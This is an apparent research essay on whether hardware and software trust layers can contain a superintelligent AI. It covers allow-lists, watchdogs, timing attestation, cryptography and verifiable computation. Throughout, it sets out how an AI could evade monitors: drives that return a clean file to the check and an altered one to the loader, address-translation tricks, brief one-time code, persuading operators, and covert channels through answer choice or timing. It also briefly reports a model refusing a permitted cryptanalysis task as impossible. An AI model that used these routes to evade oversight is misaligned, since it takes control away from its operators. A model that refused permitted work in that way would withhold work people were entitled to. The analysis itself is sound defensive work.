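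In the BlackLotus case, the list included a program it shouldn't have, and in the PKfail case, the wrong people could change the list. Neither failure involved breaking a hash function or a signature scheme.

The operators of an AI data centre could avoid much of this. They can create their own platform key, approve a few files by hash instead of everything a large company has signed, and revoke an old version without worrying about breaking other people's recovery disks. So the two cases count more against a single worldwide list than against allow-lists in general. But a private list still has the weakness that BlackLotus exploited, because a program stays approved after someone finds a flaw in it. An AI that finds flaws faster than people do would make this worse.

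### What a matching hash proves

A matching hash shows only that the bytes were the approved ones when they were checked. The approved converter may have been flawed from the beginning or built with a corrupt compiler like Thompson's.

The program can also change after it is checked and before it runs. Suppose a watchdog reads the converter from the drive and finds the right hash, and the processor then reads the file again to load it. If the AI controls the drive's firmware, the drive can return the clean file the first time and an altered one the second. To prevent this, the watchdog can read the file once into memory that nothing else can write to, hash that copy, and load it. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's executable watchdog could work this way, since every file has to pass through it.

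Something may alter the program in memory after it starts running. The processor watchdog is meant to detect this, but each freeze lasts only a millisecond. A watchdog that reads 50 gigabytes per second can read 50 megabytes in that time, so it would need 20,000 freezes to read all the memory of a one-terabyte server once.

Even if each check covered all of memory, the chance of finding altered code would depend on how long it stayed there. Suppose it is present 1% of the time and the checks come at random moments. The chance that at least one of 100 checks finds it is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and 500 checks raise this to over 99%. Repeated checks are therefore likely to catch code that has to keep coming back, but they will probably miss code that needs to run only once, for a few milliseconds, and a report afterwards may come too late. The random timing is meant to deter the AI from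 trying, since it never knows when the next check will come, but this deterrent is weak if one unobserved moment is enough for the AI to get what it wants.

The watchdog has to allow for differences between a program in memory and its file, because the operating system fills in addresses when it loads the program. Some programs also generate new machine code as they run, and that code can't have an approved hash in advance. Operators can ban such programs, but they will lose some speed and convenience.

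The monitor must also check the right part of memory. *Co-processor-based Behavior Monitoring* (2018), a paper on using a separate processor to watch for attacks, cites a 2014 attack on external hardware monitors. The attack redirects address translation, which converts the addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory. A monitor that keeps checking the old location detects nothing wrong. Separate hardware can therefore stop the AI from altering the monitor without ensuring that the monitor checks the code that is running.

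### Data that acts as code

Now suppose the converter never changes, on disk or in memory, but someone gives it a specially made PDF. If the converter mishandles the file, the file may cause it to run pieces of its own approved code in an order its programmers never intended. The allow-list doesn't block this because no new program runs.

Thiergart and colleagues describe a similar danger on accelerators, which they call a composition attack. Each operation is approved, but running them in a particular sequence sends secret data out. They suggest that firmware could enforce an approved sequence, or that operators could permit only larger combined operations that someone has verified as a whole.

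An interpreter, such as Python's, carries out instructions from another file, so it allows this kind of attack even if it has no flaws. Approving the Python interpreter by its hash does not restrict which Python files it will run. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's watchdog deals with this by hashing scripts too. But many files that people think of as documents, including spreadsheets and web pages, can also contain instructions. The operators therefore have to ask what each approved program's input can make it do.

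The watchdogs need the same care. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy give them processors in which instructions and data travel along separate paths, and claim that data from the main processor can therefore never become instructions. This helps protect against injected machine code, but such a processor can still run an interpreter that takes its instructions from the data side. The watchdog's software must also be simple enough that it never treats its input as instructions.

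An AI model is the most important example of data that acts as code. The software that runs a large language model does much the same arithmetic whichever weights it loads, but the weights determine whether the system translates a letter or searches a hypervisor for flaws. Operators should hash the weights, because a match with the approved hash shows that nobody has altered or replaced the model. But they can't predict from a match what the model will do, and nobody can yet work that out by reading the weights as a programmer reads source code. Further training changes the weights, so the operators must approve a new hash each time, usually without understanding the new version any better than the old one.

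Even with fixed weights, the model's behaviour depends on the text it receives. An AI that writes notes and reads them later is in effect writing instructions for itself. An allow-list of programs does not cover those notes, and a list of approved texts would be unworkable for a system meant to read new documents.

The draft standard handles this by treating hostile model inputs as malicious code. Outside data would stay in a separate area until it passed automated screening, and people would review anything the screening flagged. However, Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available methods are inadequate against sophisticated adversaries, and that fully addressing the threat would take research breakthroughs.

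### What an allow-list can still do

Supporters of allow-lists can accept all of this and reply that a list still removes most ways to attack. An AI at degree 2 could otherwise run any program it can write, but with a list it has to find a flaw or an interpreter among the approved programs. The example server might need only a dozen programs, which are much more realistic to study closely than the thousands on a general-purpose computer.

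An allow-list also makes a successful attack harder to sustain. Code that enters memory through a flaw disappears when the server restarts, because the AI can't save it as an approved program. The AI would have to attack again, perhaps by leaving a malicious document where the converter will read it, and each attempt gives the operators another chance to detect it.

This is a good reason to use allow-lists against human attackers and current AI systems. But a superintelligence needs only one usable route to escape, so closing 99 out of 100 may not contain it. An allow-list helps most when the approved programs are few and simple enough for people to prove correct, and when the AI can't add its own.

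The second condition conflicts with what developers want from AI. One main use Thiergart and colleagues have in mind is in a lab that has almost automated its research, where models write and run experiments all day. Having people review and sign every experiment would slow the work enormously. The draft therefore reserves the strict allow-list for machines with direct access to the weights, and assigns the AI's experiments to separate, confined machines with few privileges.

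That seems a sensible division, but it means an allow-list can't be the main protection on the machines where the AI's own code runs. The boundary around those machines has to contain any program the AI writes, which is the problem Lampson posed in 1973.

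## Checking a compromised machine with software alone

The checks so far all rely on something the AI can't change, such as a watchdog on the data bus, a TPM or an old compiler. In the strictest version of the question, the server has no trusted chip, and the AI may already have altered any software on it, including the firmware. The operators then have to work out what the server is running from the server's own responses.

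### A program that hashes itself

A program can hash its own code while it runs and stop if the hash doesn't match the expected value. This requires no support from the operating system or a special chip. An attacker could delete the check, but programmers can scatter many overlapping checks through the program so that removing one triggers another.

Wurster, van Oorschot and Somayaji (2005), in *A generic attack on checksumming-based software tamper resistance*, described an attack that works no matter how many checks there are. A processor reads memory both to fetch instructions and to load data, and a program that hashes itself loads its own code as data. The processor can translate the same address to one location for fetching instructions and another for loading data. An attacker who controls the translation, as an AI that administers the operating system does, can put altered code in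 the first location and leave the original in the second. The checks then compute the correct hash from the original while the altered code runs.

*Hardware-assisted circumvention of self-hashing software tamper resistance* (Van Oorschot, Somayaji and Wurster, 2005) found that most general-purpose processors of the time, including x86 and ARM, had features that made the attack possible. A stronger hash function doesn't help against this attack or against a hostile hypervisor.

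### Timing the answer

Timing-based attestation adds a clock and a second computer, the verifier, which the attacker doesn't control. SWATT (2004) and Pioneer (2005) were two early designs. The verifier sends the device a fresh random number. The device runs a loop that reads its memory in an order set by this number and combines what it reads into a checksum. The verifier has a copy of what the memory should contain, so it can compute the correct checksum, and its operators have measured how long an uncompromised device takes.

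The checksum depends on the random number, so malware can't prepare it in advance. To forge it, the malware has to keep a clean copy of whatever it changed and redirect some of the reads to that copy, which takes extra instructions on every pass through the loop. Those instructions should make the forged checksum arrive late, even if it is correct.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the honest loop takes 100 processor cycles and the device runs it 100 million times at 1 GHz (a billion cycles per second), so the answer arrives after 10 seconds. If forgery adds one cycle to the loop, the forged answer takes 10.1 seconds, and an accurate clock can detect the delay. But if the adversary finds a way to do the honest work in 98 cycles, the loop takes only 99 with the extra cycle. The forged answer is then ready in 9.9 seconds, and the malware can wait a tenth of a second to send it on time.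 The check therefore depends on a proof that no faster loop exists. Human experts who have spent months tuning a loop may be fairly confident that they can't improve it, but this is weak evidence that a superintelligence couldn't.

The clock also has to be precise. *Establishing Software Root of Trust Unconditionally* (Gligor and Woo, 2019) reports that typical earlier designs allowed 0.2% to 2.6% extra time because honest runs vary. In the example, a verifier that allows 2.6% accepts anything up to 10.26 seconds, so the ordinary forgery passes without any clever programming.

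*On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices* (Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues, 2009) describes attacks on this approach on small devices of the kind used in wireless sensor networks. Some of the schemes studied relied on tight time limits, and others on leaving no free memory where malware could hide. One of the general attacks reused fragments of the device's legitimate code, so the malware had to bring less of its own. Another compressed the legitimate code to make room for the malware.

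Perrig and van Doorn, who helped design both SWATT and Pioneer, replied in 2010 with what they called a refutation. Gligor and Woo cite it to support the point that some uses of these schemes don't need control-flow integrity, the property that a device executes exactly the intended instructions in the intended order. They add that the earlier designs met their own goals. This is a reasonable defence of a scheme for checking sensors, but operators who suspect that a superintelligence controls their server need control-flow integrity. Two of the 2009 critics later helped design SMART, a scheme that adds a small amount of trusted hardware. El Defrawy, Francillon and colleagues justified the addition by arguing that software-only techniques lacked concrete security guarantees.

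### Proving that no faster loop exists

Computer scientists have many proofs that a task needs at least a certain amount of time, but most are useless to a verifier. Some only establish how the time grows with the size of the task and leave out a constant factor, so a verifier can't use them to tell a loop of 100 cycles from one of 98. Others give an exact minimum that no real program achieves, for example because they count memory accesses and treat arithmetic as taking no time. If the verifier uses such a minimum as its time limit, every uncompromised device fails. If it allows more time, a forger may be able to use the extra.

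Gligor and Woo therefore looked for a task with an exact minimum that a real program can match. They chose to evaluate a polynomial by Horner's rule, which rewrites

2x³ + 3x² + 5x + 7 as ((2x + 3)x + 5)x + 7

so that each step is one multiplication and one addition. They did the arithmetic modulo a prime number p, and proved their results for an idealised computer, the concrete Word Random Access Machine (cWRAM). It has memory words of fixed length, a large instruction set like a real processor's, and at most two inputs per instruction. Every instruction takes one unit of time. On this machine, they proved, Horner's rule is the only optimal method when a program has to minimise time and memory together.

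To check a device, the verifier uses the contents of its memory as the coefficients. But an adversary who knew the coefficients in advance could prepare shortcuts, so the verifier scrambles them with random numbers. If the memory words are v₀ to v_d, the device must compute

H = (v₀ ⊕ s₀) + (v₁ ⊕ s₁)x + … + (v_d ⊕ s_d)x^d (mod p)

where ⊕ combines two numbers bit by bit. The verifier chooses x at random. Sending a random s for every memory word would take too long, and the adversary could start work on those that arrived early. The verifier therefore sends only k random numbers, r₀ to r_(k−1), and the device generates the rest:

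s_i = r₀ + r₁(i + 1) + … + r_(k−1)(i + 1)^(k−1) (mod p)

The verifier chooses k so that these numbers fill all the processor's general-purpose registers (the small, fast stores it uses for calculations), which leaves no register free for malware. The operators also fill all unused memory with content they have chosen.

The main theorem gives a minimum of k + 22 words of working memory and (6k − 4)6d units of time. An adversary who uses no more than these amounts, and less of at least one, can produce the correct answer with probability at most 3/p. For a processor with 64-bit words, p is about 9 × 10¹⁸, so the probability is at most about one in three billion billion. It depends on the verifier's random choices, and within the model, greater intelligence does not increase it.

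The published time limit looks too high. The program's outer loop runs d times, and each pass takes eight instructions plus 6(k − 1) in an inner loop. The total is (6k + 2)d, roughly a sixth of the published figure. Gligor and Woo's measurements fit the lower number. With k = 64, each coefficient took about 60 times as long as in an ordinary polynomial, where the lower number implies 64 times and the published one 380. A verifier that used the published limit would give a forger several times as long as an honest device needs. The mistake, if it is one, may be easy to fix, but the method needs an exact limit and a proof of it.

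Disk controllers, network cards and other devices in a computer also have their own processors and memory, and attackers have hidden malware in all of these. If the verifier checks the devices one after another, malware on an unchecked device can reinfect one that has already passed. A fast device can also do some of a slower one's work. The verifier therefore checks all the devices at the same time and gives the faster ones longer polynomials, so they all finish together. If c devices pass, the chance that malware survives anywhere is at most 9c/p. For 16 devices with 32-bit words, this is less than one in eight million, and a second run reduces it to less than one in 70 trillion.

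The polynomial doesn't cover every bit of each memory word, so once the devices have passed, the verifier checks their full contents with an ordinary hash function. This second check needs no time limit because no malware is left to interfere.

### What "unconditional" still assumes

Gligor and Woo call their result unconditional because it does not rely on secret keys, a trusted chip in the device or a limit on the adversary's computing power. Their adversary can break all cryptography that depends on hard mathematical problems, extract every secret stored on the device and rewrite the checking program without taking any time. The defenders need only true random numbers and a correct specification of the hardware.

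A correct specification is hard to produce because it must list every memory and processor in the machine. If it omits even one controller, malware can store the code it displaced there. The theorem shows that no program can run faster than the honest one without using more working memory. A program that uses more memory might still be faster, so the defence depends on the machine having no memory to spare.

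Real hardware also differs from the model, in which every instruction takes one unit of time. On Gligor and Woo's test board, switching off the caches, which hold recently used data close to the processor, made the calculation 53 times slower. An adversary could therefore save a lot of time by loading the right data into the caches before the clock starts. Gligor and Woo's program clears or disables the caches first. It also disables virtual memory, which turns off the address translation that defeats self-hashing programs. The adversary could try to skip these instructions, but this would alter the memory under test or take extra time, and the chance of doing so undetected is at most 6/p.

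The verifier itself has to be trustworthy and out of the adversary's reach. Gligor and Woo imagine attaching it to the machine's main bus, much like the separate management processors that Intel and AMD build into their chips, but without the flaws that have let attackers plant malware in them. The method therefore still needs trusted hardware, but moves it from the suspect machine to a much simpler one, which people may be able to check properly. In an article in Research Features, Gligor argues that a simple external verifier is enough, and that its users can establish its trustworthiness without relying on other unverified components. On the scale of control, the method requires that the AI did not design or build the verifier.

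Finally, the device must answer without outside help, because a faster computer elsewhere could calculate the answer for it. Gligor and Woo want a direct connection to the verifier, with a delay so short and steady that any exchange with another machine would show up in the timing. Operators can also unplug the network cables, which is easy and doesn't rely on timing.

### From a small board to an AI server

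Six years later, Doku and Dinda (2025) built what they describe in *TrustCheckpoints* as the first working system based on this theory. They used a RockPro64, a small ARM computer, with a Raspberry Pi Pico as the timer. Before each check, the board restores a saved copy of a known good state. It then evaluates the polynomial over 192 KB of fast on-chip memory, 500 times in a row, in a scrambled order. To survive, malware has to keep swapping itself with the original contents, using slower memory elsewhere.

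Doku and Dinda ran 50 honest checks and simulated each of two attacks 50 times. Both attacks moved a single word out of the on-chip memory on every pass. An honest check took about 9.59 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.0002 seconds, and the attacks added about 0.004 and 0.001 seconds. All three statistical tests they tried caught every attack, and the worst of the tests gave false alarms in 9% of cases. This is a large improvement on the earlier designs, since even the longer delay is less than 0.05% of the time an honest check takes.

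But the simulated malware used the honest loop and added a swap to it. The experiment therefore shows that the clock can detect a small delay, not that nobody can write a faster loop. Doku and Dinda argue that nobody can, because each step needs the result of the previous one, which also determines the next address to read. In their published algorithm, however, the addresses depend only on the verifier's random seed. The calculation isn't strictly sequential either. The earlier example also equals

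(3x² + 7) + x(2x² + 5)

and a processor can work on the two brackets at the same time. This takes extra working memory, which a full set of registers should deny the adversary. It may not matter much on the RockPro64, whose cores can do little in parallel. Server processors can do far more at once and have large additional sets of registers, which the verifier would have to fill or switch off. The honest program could use the faster arrangement too, but the cWRAM proof, in which instructions run one at a time, would no longer establish that it was the fastest.

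Memory size is also a problem, though probably a manageable one. Gligor and Woo's calculation took close to 700 seconds for 512 MB. Doku and Dinda needed 28 minutes for one pass through 4 GB on one core, and at that rate a server with one terabyte would take about five days. Many cores could share the work, and Gligor and Woo describe how to divide memory into segments for this. Doku and Dinda's shortcut is to check the on-chip memory first, then let the code there hash everything else. This reintroduces an ordinary hash function, so the result isn't strictly unconditional, but few people would object to relying on one.

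The number of devices hardly affects the chance that malware survives the check. Gligor and Woo's example allows for 16 processor cores and controllers, while an AI server may have hundreds. Even with 1,000 devices and 32-bit words, the chance is about one in 240,000 after one run and less than one in 50 billion after two. The difficulty is getting all the devices to start and finish together, with every clock held at a fixed speed and nothing else using the memory.

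The accelerators that run the AI model are the hardest part to check. Gligor and Woo exclude graphics processors in a footnote, arguing that malware in them doesn't survive a power-off. That may be true of their working memory, but accelerators also have firmware, which the draft standard for AI labs treats as something to protect. An accelerator that keeps running during the check is also well placed to help malware pass it, because it has thousands of parallel units and is inside the same machine, so unplugging the network doesn't disconnect it.

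Doku and Dinda identify another obstacle on x86 processors, which many servers use. The firmware can use system management interrupts to pause whatever the processor is doing and run its own code. This firmware is largely opaque and operators can't validate it, so it could hide malware. Doku and Dinda conclude that dependable checks need some hardware support, including a locked clock frequency, a way to silence other devices and a very steady link to the verifier. They want all of this hardware to be open to inspection.

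Both teams tested small ARM boards, and a standard AI server doesn't meet their assumptions. A company could design a server that comes closer to meeting them, with fewer controllers, complete documentation and a dedicated port for the verifier. The operators would then be relying on specially built hardware again, although the check would no longer depend on a secret key in that hardware.

Even a perfect version of the check would be useful only for recovery. It runs before the server starts work and overwrites whatever was in memory, so it can't supervise a running AI. If operators suspect that an AI has altered a server's firmware, they currently have to trust a chip that the AI may have subverted, or replace the machine. A sound timing check would let them establish that the server was clean and restart from a known state. If they then load the same AI with the same permissions, it can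 try to alter the firmware again.

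## Which barriers greater intelligence can and cannot overcome

Within its model, Gligor and Woo's timing check holds however clever the adversary is. The case for a trust layer needs all its barriers to be like this, but barriers differ in what they rest on:

- Unconditional barriers hold whatever the adversary can compute. There is a proof that no attack works as long as a few conditions hold, such as a key being random and secret.
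- Computational barriers hold as long as some mathematical problem is too hard to solve in practice. Nearly all ciphers, hashes and digital signatures are of this kind, and nobody has proved that the problems behind them are hard.
- Empirical barriers hold only because nobody has found a way round them. A hypervisor without known flaws is an example.

### A code that no computer can break

The best-known unconditional barrier is the one-time pad, which encrypts a message with a random key of the same length. Suppose the operators want to send a colleague the word STOP. They number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25 and pick four random letters as the key, say HDUL. They add each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, starting again at A after Z, and get ZWIA. The colleague, who has the same key, subtracts it and reads STOP.

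An AI that intercepts ZWIA can easily try all 456,976 possible keys, but this only produces every possible four-letter message once. The key HDUL gives STOP, the key LHEN gives OPEN, and the operators were equally likely to pick either key, so the AI knows no more than it did before. In the 1940s the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power learns nothing about a message encrypted this way except its length.

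The key to a one-time pad must be truly random, stay secret and never be used twice. A contributor to *planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, a LessWrong discussion, points out that the one-time pad failed unexpectedly during the Second World War. The Soviet Union, for example, issued some pages of key twice. Subtracting one message from another encrypted with the same key removes the key, so American codebreakers were able to read part of the Soviet traffic.

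A trust layer also needs more than secrecy. If the AI can alter the message on its way and correctly guesses that it is STOP, it can change ZWIA to VSYY, which the colleague will decrypt as OPEN. There is an unconditional remedy for this too. For each order, the operators and the watchdog share two secret random numbers, a and b. The operators turn the order into a number m and send it with a tag

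t = am + b (mod p)

where p is a large prime. Even after seeing one order and its tag, a forger can only guess the tag for a different order, with a 1 in p chance of being right. If p has 39 digits, the chance is at most 1 in 10³⁸.

Both methods protect messages between people and equipment, but they don't restrict what a program does on a processor. They also rely on stored keys, which the AI may be able to access without solving any mathematical problem.

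### What the key-search figure leaves out

One-time pads are inconvenient because the key is as long as everything it encrypts. Ordinary ciphers use a short key again and again, so an adversary with unlimited computing power could find it by trying every possibility. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Governable AI*, a proposal for checking an AI's commands against fixed rules, worked out how long that would take for a 256-bit key. They gave each of the world's 8 billion people a processor with 128 cores running at 3 GHz, and generously assumed that each core could test a key in one clock cycle. Together the processors test

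8 × 10⁹ × 128 × 3 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ keys per second.

There are 2²⁵⁶, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷, possible keys, and on average the search finds the right one halfway through. This takes about 1.9 × 10⁵⁵ seconds, or 6 × 10⁴⁷ years.

Wang and colleagues conclude that even an infinitely intelligent AI could break such a cipher only by exhaustive search, if the underlying mathematical assumptions hold. The main dispute is whether they do. If they don't, a sufficiently clever adversary might break the cipher without an exhaustive search.

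RSA, a widely used public-key scheme, shows how much cleverness can reduce the work of an attack. Its public key contains a number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can forge signatures. If the number is 2,048 bits long, trying every possible factor takes up to 2¹⁰²⁴ divisions, far more work than the search above. But the best published method for ordinary computers needs about 2¹¹² steps, so mathematicians have already cut the work by a factor of about 2⁹⁰⁰. In 1994 Peter Shor found an algorithm that would factor the number in a practical time on a large quantum computer, which nobody has yet built. Shor's approach would solve all three problems that Wang and colleagues give as examples of well-established hard problems, namely factoring, discrete logarithms and elliptic curves.

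Such discoveries can greatly shorten a search. If someone found a method that halved the exponent, from 2²⁵⁶ to 2¹²⁸ steps, the same 8 billion processors would need about 1.8 billion years. Halving it again would cut the time to three milliseconds. Nobody can prove that such methods don't exist, even for the best ciphers. A proof that a family of ciphers stays hard to break as its keys get longer would also prove that P ≠ NP, one of the most famous open problems in computer science.

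Hashes matter more to a trust layer than ciphers do, but they have their own weakness. For a good 256-bit hash, finding a second file that matches a given approved file takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, while finding any two files that match each other takes only about 2¹²⁸. The second figure applies if the AI writes the programs submitted for approval, because it could prepare a harmless program and a harmful one with the same hash, then submit the harmless one. Finding such a pair is still far out of reach for SHA-256, a standard hash function. But people once trusted the hash function MD5 too, and in 2004 researchers showed how to find matching files for it quickly. In 2012 security companies discovered that the Flame malware had used this weakness to forge a Microsoft signature. The operators can make a pair prepared in advance useless by adding a fresh random number to each program after the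 AI submits it and before they hash it.

### What AI has done to cryptography so far

Cryptanalysis, the search for weaknesses in ciphers and similar schemes, suits AI unusually well. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) points out that anyone can check a claimed attack by running it, for example by testing whether a proposed key decrypts the message. An AI can therefore try a large number of ideas and discard the failures without human help. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a set of tests for this skill, notes that a single break affects every system built on the broken scheme at once, and that replacing schemes embedded in hardware and firmware takes years.

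*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, describes two attacks found with its model Claude Mythos Preview. The more damaging one was against HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate in a competition held by NIST, the US standards agency, and human experts had reviewed it for more than two years. It relies on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*, the model found a previously unnoticed symmetry in HAWK's lattice after 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. One copy of the model had judged the idea infeasible before another worked out how to use it. The researcher in charge was not a lattice expert and mostly managed the project.

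Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja złamała szyfr w 60 godzin* gives the number of operations needed before and after the discovery:

| Version | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 (a test version) | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

This reduces the work of attacking the smallest version of HAWK by a factor of 67 million. Recovering a key took 3 hours and 42 minutes on one 96-core server, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES*. The larger versions still can't be broken in practice, but their security margin is much smaller. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew the scheme.

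The other attack was on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, which scrambles data in ten rounds when the key is 128 bits long. The model attacked a seven-round version and improved on the best earlier attacks by a factor of 200 to 800. At first it refused to try because it considered further progress impossible, but it made the attempt after a researcher asked for new ideas. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* describes this as a common failing, in which a model gives up on an approach because it is described as blocked in the literature. Relying on later models to have the same failing would be unwise.

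The AES attack still needs an impractical amount of specially chosen data, and full AES is unaffected. An 800-fold speedup would also do little against a 256-bit key, because the search would still take about 2 × 10⁵² seconds.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four more papers, based on work by an unreleased Claude model. One describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two lattice-based standards that are replacing RSA and similar schemes. According to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026), the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations against even the lowest security levels. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a panel of 21 independent cryptographers found this to be much more than the best known attacks need, which are also impractical.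 The result matters for longer keys. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, if NIST enlarged the standards in a certain way, their resistance to quantum computers would grow much more slowly than people had believed. The panel expects other researchers to improve the attack and doesn't know whether it could ever become practical.

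AI has therefore badly damaged one candidate scheme and no deployed standard. The damage is modest compared with breaking the internet's encryption, but systems far short of superintelligence did it, in HAWK's case within days. The results also give some guidance on which schemes to use. HAWK and the two standards use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes them compact and fast but gives an attacker more to exploit. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones.

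The operators of a single trust layer don't need compact signatures, so they can choose a signature scheme that relies only on a hash function. They can also require a second signature from a scheme with different mathematics, so that a forger has to break both. I expect this combination to be among the last parts of the trust layer to fail, although nobody can quantify that.

### Barriers with only a good record behind them

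Most of a trust layer rests on neither a proof nor a well-studied mathematical problem. *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, a 2012 LessWrong post, describes cryptography as a hopeful exception in a field where defences keep failing. Its author was struck that even dedicated security programs such as OpenSSH had flaws in their design and code. Cryptographic software mixes the kinds of barrier, since a flawed program may run a sound cipher. Claude Mythos Preview also found programming mistakes in several major cryptographic libraries.

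The example server's defences can be sorted in the same way:

| Defence | What it rests on | How a cleverer adversary might get past it |
|---|---|---|
| One-time tags on the operators' orders | A proof, if the keys are random and secret | Find where the operators keep the keys |
| Hashes of approved programs | A hard problem | Find a faster way to make two files match |
| Signature on the allow-list | A hard problem | Find a faster way to forge it |
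| Separation between virtual machines | No known flaw | Find a flaw |
| No network connection | No known alternative route | Find another route, or persuade someone to provide one |

Researchers at the think tank RAND are more hopeful about such defences. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, by Vermeer and Heitzenrater, summarises RAND's 2025 report, which hypothesises that reliable safeguards against a superintelligence are feasible. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that any superintelligence would still be subject to the limits of computation, information theory and physics, and that engineers could build safeguards on those limits, as they already do against human attackers.

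Vermeer and Heitzenrater imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who want to exchange a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to intercept. AIvan gains greater and greater powers, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics. Alice and Bob respond by moving their keys offline, shielding their equipment against radio leaks, adopting post-quantum algorithms and finally using a one-time pad made from true randomness, which no computation can break. Vermeer and Heitzenrater claim that each layer makes AIvan use more time, computing power or energy and makes detection more likely, which gives people a chance to respond. They don't claim that the layers make Alice and Bob invulnerable.

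A critic can answer that human attackers have got past several of these safeguards. Disconnecting computers from the network did not stop Stuxnet, which reached Iranian infrastructure on a flash drive. A one-time pad doesn't help if AIvan persuades Bob to read the message aloud. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion may fail and risks exposing the AI, and that operators can require several people to approve anything important. The critic can also object that a chance to respond is valuable only if the AI's abilities grow slowly enough for people to use that chance.

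The example also leaves out the hardest part of containment. Alice and Bob want nothing from AIvan, so they can try to shut it out completely. But the operators of the example server want the AI's answers, and a one-time pad can't make those answers safe to read. RAND's hypothesis is therefore more convincing for protecting keys, orders and infrastructure from an AI than for containing one that people use. RAND itself treats the matter as open, still asking on its *Planning and Preparedness* page what practical safeguards, "if any", could constrain a superintelligence.

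### When a weak checker is enough

Douglas_Reay's *Trustworthy Computing* (2018), a LessWrong article, suggests that only some checks require a checker as intelligent as the system it checks. The article imagines a group of AIs that police one another with the help of several programs. One of these, the Gateway, controls which programs may run on the group's computers. It starts a program once every member has signed a message identifying that program by its hash. The Gateway only has to compare signatures and hashes using a fixed rule, so it can be far simpler than the AIs it controls.

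Other jobs require judgement. A Monitor inspects the inner workings of one AI and decides whether it still meets the agreed standards, and a Sheriff has to defeat an AI that goes rogue. Douglas_Reay argues that these programs must roughly keep pace with the most capable members, so the group regularly replaces each Monitor with a better one. Even this might fail if a rogue AI suddenly became much more efficient. For example, in a group of 20 members, a rogue with one member's computing power might discover how to work a thousand times more efficiently. If every member lent the Sheriff 90% of its resources, the Sheriff would have the computing power of 18 members, and the rogue would have the equivalent of 1,000. The article proposes that the Gateway control all the resources the rogue needs, so that the group can cut it off without having to outthink it.

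A Sheriff powerful enough to win might also be too complex for the others to check. Douglas_Reay thinks a short, limited task makes this less dangerous, but concedes that the Sheriff might persuade people to give it everything.

Even against a superintelligence, a simple trust layer can perform mechanical checks, such as matching a hash or refusing a network connection, if its code is sound. But it can't reliably judge whether a new program is harmless or whether an answer is manipulative.

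Some judgements do become mechanical if the checker asks for the right evidence, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test for the product of two matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Suppose the AI claims that AB = C, where each matrix has n rows and n columns. The ordinary way to calculate the product takes about n³ multiplications. Freivalds's test takes about 3n²:

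1. The AI commits to C.
2. The checker picks a random column r of n zeros and ones.
3. The checker calculates Br, then A(Br), and separately Cr.
4. If A(Br) and Cr differ, C is wrong.

For a small example, take

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8] and C = [19 22; 43 51],

with a semicolon between the rows. The last entry of C should be 50. If r is (0, 1), then Br is (6, 8) and A(Br) is (22, 50), but Cr is (22, 51), so the checker catches the error. It also catches it with (1, 1), but not with (1, 0) or (0, 0). The chance of missing the error in one round is therefore 1/2.

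If the AI returns a wrong matrix C as the product of A and B, C passes one round of the check with probability at most 1/2, however the AI chooses its errors. Because C is wrong, AB − C has at least one nonzero entry. When AB − C is multiplied by r, a random vector of 0s and 1s, one position in r multiplies that entry. Changing this position from 0 to 1 changes the result in that row, whatever the other positions contain, so at most one of the two values can make the result zero. After 40 rounds with fresh random numbers, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/2⁴⁰, or about 10⁻¹². For matrices with 10,000 rows, all 40 rounds together take about an eightieth of the work of calculating the product.

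This barrier is unconditional, but the AI must not learn r in advance. If it knew that r would be (1, 0), the test would miss any errors it put in the second column. Most of the arithmetic in a large neural network consists of matrix products, so a small trusted computer could use the test to check a large untrusted accelerator. Freivalds's test assumes exact arithmetic, so the operators would have to allow for rounding or use whole numbers.

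Interactive proofs extend the idea by letting the checker ask questions. Suppose a colour-blind woman has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her, and someone claims that they are different colours. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them out and asks whether she did. If the balls were identical, the other person could only guess, and would get 40 answers right in a row about once in a trillion attempts. After 40 right answers, she can therefore be almost certain that the colours differ, even though she can't see the difference.

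In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and independently László Babai, introduced interactive proofs, in which a checker with a modest computer and random numbers questions a prover that may have unlimited computing power. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that such proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long that takes. On these problems, a superintelligence can't convince a careful human checker of something false, except by extraordinary luck.

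But these methods only verify that an answer is correct. They don't show why the AI supplied it or what else the accelerator did in the meantime. If a question has many correct answers, the AI can also send information through its choice among them. For example, it could send ten bits by choosing among 1,024 equally good proofs, and the checker would accept any of them. A matrix product has only one correct value, so the AI can't send information this way, but it could still do so by varying how long it takes to reply.

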